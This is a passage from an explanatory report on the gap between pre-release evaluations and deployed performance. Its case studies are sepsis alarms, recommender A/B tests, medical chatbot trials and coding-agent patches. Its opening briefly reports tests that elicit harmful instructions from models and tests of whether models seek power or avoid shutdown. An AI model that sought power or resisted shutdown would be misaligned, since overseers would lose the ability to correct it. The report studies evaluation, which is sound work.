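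Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses replies that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by 17 percentage points on average.

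They also tested whether different job instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, would lead a model to seek power or avoid being switched off. The model chose between two actions in invented situations. Forecasts for the worst instructions were off by an average of 5 points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Forecasts are most needed when no instructions in the test made the bad choice more likely than the good one, and in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. Choices between two written options may also be a poor guide to what a model would do in open-ended work.

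All these experiments drew the test and the simulated deployment from the same set of generated prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and differ only in number. The results therefore support extrapolating to a sample up to about a thousand times larger, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating a million-fold.

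The assumption that test prompts resemble those users will send is least plausible for misuse, because people who want harmful instructions change their prompts when the first ones fail. Users may also find new applications for a more capable model. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from earlier real use or a small trial release, then repeating the forecast after launch with prompts from actual users. The updated forecast can account for new kinds of prompts only after some users have started sending them.

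## Studies of systems in use: hospitals, online services and chatbot users

Once a system is in use, outsiders can compare its results with the figures from before release. Researchers have done this for a hospital alarm, online recommendations, medical chatbots and coding agents. The pre-release figures were often too optimistic, but the reasons differed, and a study's design limits which reasons researchers can distinguish.

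### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine.

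AUC stands for the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve plots the share of septic patients the alarm catches against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, as the threshold is lowered. The AUC equals the probability that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without sepsis, so random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5. Suppose three septic patients have scores of 9, 6 and 3, and four others have scores of 7, 4, 2 and 1. The septic patient has the higher score in 9 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

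Because each pair contains one patient with sepsis and one without, the AUC does not depend on how common sepsis is. Pure label shift leaves it unchanged, so a different sepsis rate at Michigan could not by itself explain the drop. The AUC also does not measure how much work the alarm creates for staff. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, only 12% of which involved sepsis, and missed 67% of the septic patients.

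### New definition or new patients?

Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic relied on billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients.

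Changing the definition of sepsis is a conditional shift, because the same medical record now has a different correct answer. In the small example, if a new definition counts the patient who scored 4 as septic instead of the one who scored 6, the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.67 even though the patients and scores are the same. If only the patient mix has changed, which is a covariate shift, an evaluator can correct the AUC by weighting each pair of patients by the product of their importance weights. The 2021 study changed both the hospital and the definition, so its results don't show how much of the drop came from each.

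*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same hospital, used 77,582 hospitalisations and took each patient's highest score within three different periods. It kept the patients and the definition the same and changed only the period from which scores were counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
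|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before that and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the septic cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score, and the model was then partly predicting what the doctor already knew. Some of the decline may also have occurred because a shorter period gives the model less data and fewer chances to produce a high score.

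If each case is one moment in a patient's stay, the problem is a covariate shift. The useful moments come before treatment, but the model does best on those after it. Developers can correct this before release, unlike a disputed definition, if they have time-stamped records and leave out the scores from after treatment.

Patient mix seems to matter too. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals whose patients had more sepsis, more cancer or more other conditions. Other serious illnesses can look like sepsis, which would make it harder to tell which patients have it. But the hospitals also differ in how their staff test, treat and keep records, so this comparison can't separate covariate shift from conditional shift.

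*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and estimated an AUC of 0.65. Sampling error could explain almost none of the variation between hospitals, so 0.65 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, starting right after each system turned it on.

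| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Septic cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic's figures predicted performance much better this time, and at two of the four systems the model did better than Epic had reported. One plausible reason is that the labels now matched. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic trained the second version on Sepsis-3, an international definition, and the four-system study used that definition too. Each system had also fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so the study can't show how the model would have done without fine-tuning.

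The first version kept running in the background, so the two versions could be compared on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and was lower than the new version's at every site, so a buyer comparing the two would have ranked them the same way at any site.

The alert threshold transferred poorly between hospitals. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, while a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory. The share of flagged patients who have sepsis also depends on how common sepsis is. At Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, as did 13% of those flagged. If Michigan's sepsis rate were 1.8%, as at MetroHealth, and nothing else changed, only 6% of flagged patients would have sepsis, though the AUC would still be 0.82.

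The last column of the table covers patients who met the criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises against using scores that early, but a hospital still has to care for these patients. If they count as missed, the alarm at Michigan caught 42% of septic patients, not 60%.

### Recommendations: offline estimates and live tests

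Online services can check a forecast much faster than hospitals can. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to a new system and the rest to the old one, then compares the results. Before the test, it can estimate the new system's performance offline by applying importance weights to logs from the old system. Here the input is a visitor together with the recommendation they saw, and the weight is the new system's probability of showing that recommendation to that visitor divided by the old system's.

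Companies have an advantage here over most evaluators, because their own software chose the recommendations. If it recorded the probabilities, the weights are known exactly. But the weights can be very large. A page that displays six of 20 products in order has about 28 million possible versions, and the old system will have shown almost none of the ones that the new system is most likely to show. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018), a study from the advertising company Criteo, explains that this makes ordinary importance weighting too variable. Doubly robust estimates do not help much, because even a perfect model of how often people click can't predict which visitors will click, so most of the noise remains.

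The usual remedy is to clip the weights, but this can reverse the conclusion. Suppose half of a shop's visits come from regulars. They click on product A 2% of the time and on product B 3% of the time. The old system shows them B on 10% of visits and A on the rest, while the new one would show them B on 90%. Other visitors see the same products under either system and click 1% of the time. The weights are 9 for regulars who saw B, 1/9 for regulars who saw A, and 1 for everyone else.

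| Quantity | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Old system | 1.55% |
| New system, true rate | 1.95% |
| New system, weights clipped at 5 | 1.35% |
| New system, clipped, then divided by the average weight | 1.69% |
| New system, clipped, then divided by the average weight in each group | 1.92% |

The new system is better, but clipping makes it look worse than the old one. Clipping lowers the estimate, as it does for losses, but here a lower estimate means worse performance. The bias is largest when the two systems differ most.

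Dividing by the average clipped weight gets the direction right here but not the size, because the regulars, whose weights were clipped, still count for too little. Gilotte and colleagues proposed two estimators that normalise more locally, one within groups of similar cases and the other case by case. They compared the estimators with business results from live A/B tests at Criteo and reported that the new ones performed better.

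A disagreement between the offline estimate and the live test can have several causes, which the A/B test helps narrow down. The click rate of users who stay on the old system shows whether visitors or their habits have changed since the logs were made. If it has dropped from 1.55% to 1.40%, something outside the new system has changed, though the change may not have affected both systems equally. If it is still 1.55%, clipping and sampling error are the first causes to check. To tell whether the visitors or their habits changed, researchers also need to compare click rates among similar visitors.

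The more recent *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses the weights in the live test itself. Two versions of a system often make the same choice. If they agree on 90% of visits, those visits add noise to the comparison but no real difference. In the simplest case, removing that noise cuts the variance to about a tenth. When the two versions have no useful overlap, the method reduces to the ordinary comparison of averages. The paper still treats the live test as the standard for judging a system, which seems right, since the weights can only change how much each observed response counts.

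### Members of the public using medical chatbots

For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the outcome that matters is what the person does next. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people invented medical scenarios, one at a time from a set of ten, and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

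| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. Because the trial was randomised, this is good evidence about the effect of providing these chatbots. Randomisation alone can't show where the failure occurred, because two things changed between testing the models alone and the trial. The models' input changed from a complete scenario to only what people chose to type, and the graded outcome changed from the model's answer to the person's.

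Replaying real users' messages before release, as in deployment simulation, would test a model on the incomplete messages people send, but it would not show whether people understand or follow the reply. An evaluator can learn that only by comparing the advice in each conversation with the decision the person then made.

The mix of scenarios was the same in both rows, so reweighting the ten scenarios would not have predicted the result. Testing people and models separately would not have predicted it either. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about where to seek care. Language models were right 57.8% to 76.0% of the time and lay people 47.3% to 62.4%. People using a model would not necessarily score between the two or higher, because they may treat its answer as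 one piece of evidence among several. In interviews for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), users relied on such tools mainly to gather and analyse information, and made the final decision themselves.

A simulation in which one language model plays the patient and another the adviser is a cheaper substitute for a trial with people. In the study by Bean and colleagues, such simulations did not predict the real participants' failures. *ChatBench* (2025) compares people's conversations with simulated ones on non-medical test questions. Its simulator greatly overestimated how well people would do because it could not reproduce their mistakes, which probably also explains the result of Bean and colleagues. Fine-tuning the simulator on real conversations brought its results closer to those of real users.

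In *ChatBench*, testing the model alone helped predict which questions people using it would do better on, but not how accurate they would be. GPT-4o's accuracy on a question when it answered in free text had a correlation of 0.49 with the accuracy of people using it, and the two differed by 20 points on average. A fine-tuned simulator did better, but it had to be trained on recorded conversations with people, which are some of the data it is meant to replace. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compares real and simulated users separately on how they rate assistants and on whether they reach the right answer. A simulator could match real users on one measure but not the other. It might rank the assistants correctly while overstating how helpful they all are.

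The participants in the medical trial were not ill. Real patients may describe their own symptoms better, or they may panic. The models in the trial are also now old. A newer chatbot that asks more questions could narrow the gap, but a higher score on complete scenarios would not show that it had done so.

### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject

Developers commonly grade coding agents with automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an agent's patch (a proposed change to the code) succeeds if it passes tests based on the original human fix. However, a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a patch, and they consider more than the tests. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents often wrote working code that could not be used without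 changes, but it covered only 18 tasks.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The maintainers, who were not told which patches came from AI, also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

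On average, the share of problems for which maintainers would merge the patch was 35 percentage points lower than the share for which the patch passed the tests. Some of that gap reflects strict or inconsistent reviewing, since the maintainers also rejected a third of the successful human patches. METR therefore divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 68%, which reduced the gap to 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking other code or not solving the problem.

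The two figures describe the same patches for the same problems, so in the exact split of the difference the covariate term is zero. The whole gap is conditional, because the loss on a given problem has changed. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 80% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, and maintainers would merge half of the passing patches of each kind. The merge rates are then 40% and 20%. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, the agent scores 60% on the tests and 30% with maintainers. Reweighting the problems can't produce 30%, because every weighted test score is between 40% and 80%. Even if a weighted score did match the merge rate in another case, it would do so by overstating the number of hard problems, not by measuring what maintainers want.

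Labeling patches by whether maintainers would accept them does correct the prediction. If maintainers review a random 100 of the patches that pass the tests, they can estimate the acceptable share to within about ten percentage points. The evaluator also needs to check patches that fail, since tests can be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests attached to a human patch may check details of that solution and reject other valid ones. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every failing patch, but in a small, non-random check it found an exception on one of 27 problems.

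The change in criterion may also affect how models rank. METR estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a human.

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |

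GPT-5 falls from second place to last, which fits METR's finding that its code quality was weaker than the Anthropic models'. But the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks, and METR warns that these estimates are unstable, so the order of the lower three models is only suggestive. The evidence that the scores overstate every model's performance is much stronger.

The reviews were not fully realistic, because maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study came out in 2025, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown.

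### Which cases get studied, and whose outcomes get recorded

Large failures attract more attention than small gaps between test results and later performance, so well-known cases are a poor guide to how often tests mislead. The review that reported an AUC of 0.65 for the first sepsis model also covered Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.73 for that model, and the pooled result from five studies was 0.70, a difference of 0.03.

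The opposite bias is also possible. Hospitals that publish validation studies have the staff and data to do so, and may also be better at fine-tuning a model and choosing a threshold. Many health systems adopt sepsis models without checking them locally, as Wong, Currey and colleagues note, so nobody knows how well the models work there.

Study results also depend on who takes part and which tasks they submit. METR ran a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, because they expected AI to save them a lot of time on that work, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The raw results therefore probably understate the benefit. Randomising the remaining tasks gives a fair comparison only for those tasks.

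### When deployment changes its own distribution

A system in use can change the cases and outcomes measured later. Let Q₀ be the distribution of cases before a model's release and Q₁ the distribution once people act on its output. Even a test on a perfect sample from Q₀ estimates R(Q₀), while users experience R(Q₁). The difference can make a good model look bad, or the reverse.

Suppose a sepsis alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of these cases. The alarm's measured precision then falls from 40% to 20%, because the 20 patients whose sepsis was prevented count as false alarms.

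Alerts can also make measured precision too high. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if a doctor has ordered a culture and antibiotics. Suppose 10 of 100 flagged patients would have met this definition without the alerts. If the alerts prompt doctors to test and treat another 10 of the 100 who already have failing organs, measured precision doubles from 10% to 20%, even though the alarm is no better at finding patients whom doctors would otherwise have treated too late.

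Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for this effect. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch to the new version. All four health systems had already used the old alarm, so the switch was less disruptive than introducing a first alarm would have been. Both facts make a large distortion less likely, but doctors could still have ordered tests earlier, or for different patients, without changing the overall rate.

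Running a model silently avoids the feedback because nobody sees its scores. The four health systems could not run both versions silently because their staff depended on the alerts. A silent trial also cannot show whether patients do better once doctors respond to the alerts, which is what a hospital most wants to know. Finding that out requires comparing similar patients treated with and without the alerts, ideally assigned at random.

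A recommendation system's logs contain no clicks on products it never displayed, so a developer who trains the next version on those logs may conclude that nobody wants them. Showing a few recommendations at random provides data on some of these products, although some of the recommendations will be poor. A/B tests can also miss effects that appear after a full release. If a new advertising system changes how much companies bid, a test on 1% of users may barely affect their bids, while a full release would have its full effect.

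Selectively recorded outcomes make these effects harder to see. The four-system study of the revised sepsis model counts a patient as free of sepsis if no doctor ordered the culture and antibiotics. If that patient did have sepsis, the study records a miss by the model as a correct negative and a correct alarm as a false positive. More records of the same kind would not correct either mistake. The hospitals would have to test some patients whom neither the doctors nor the model suspected.
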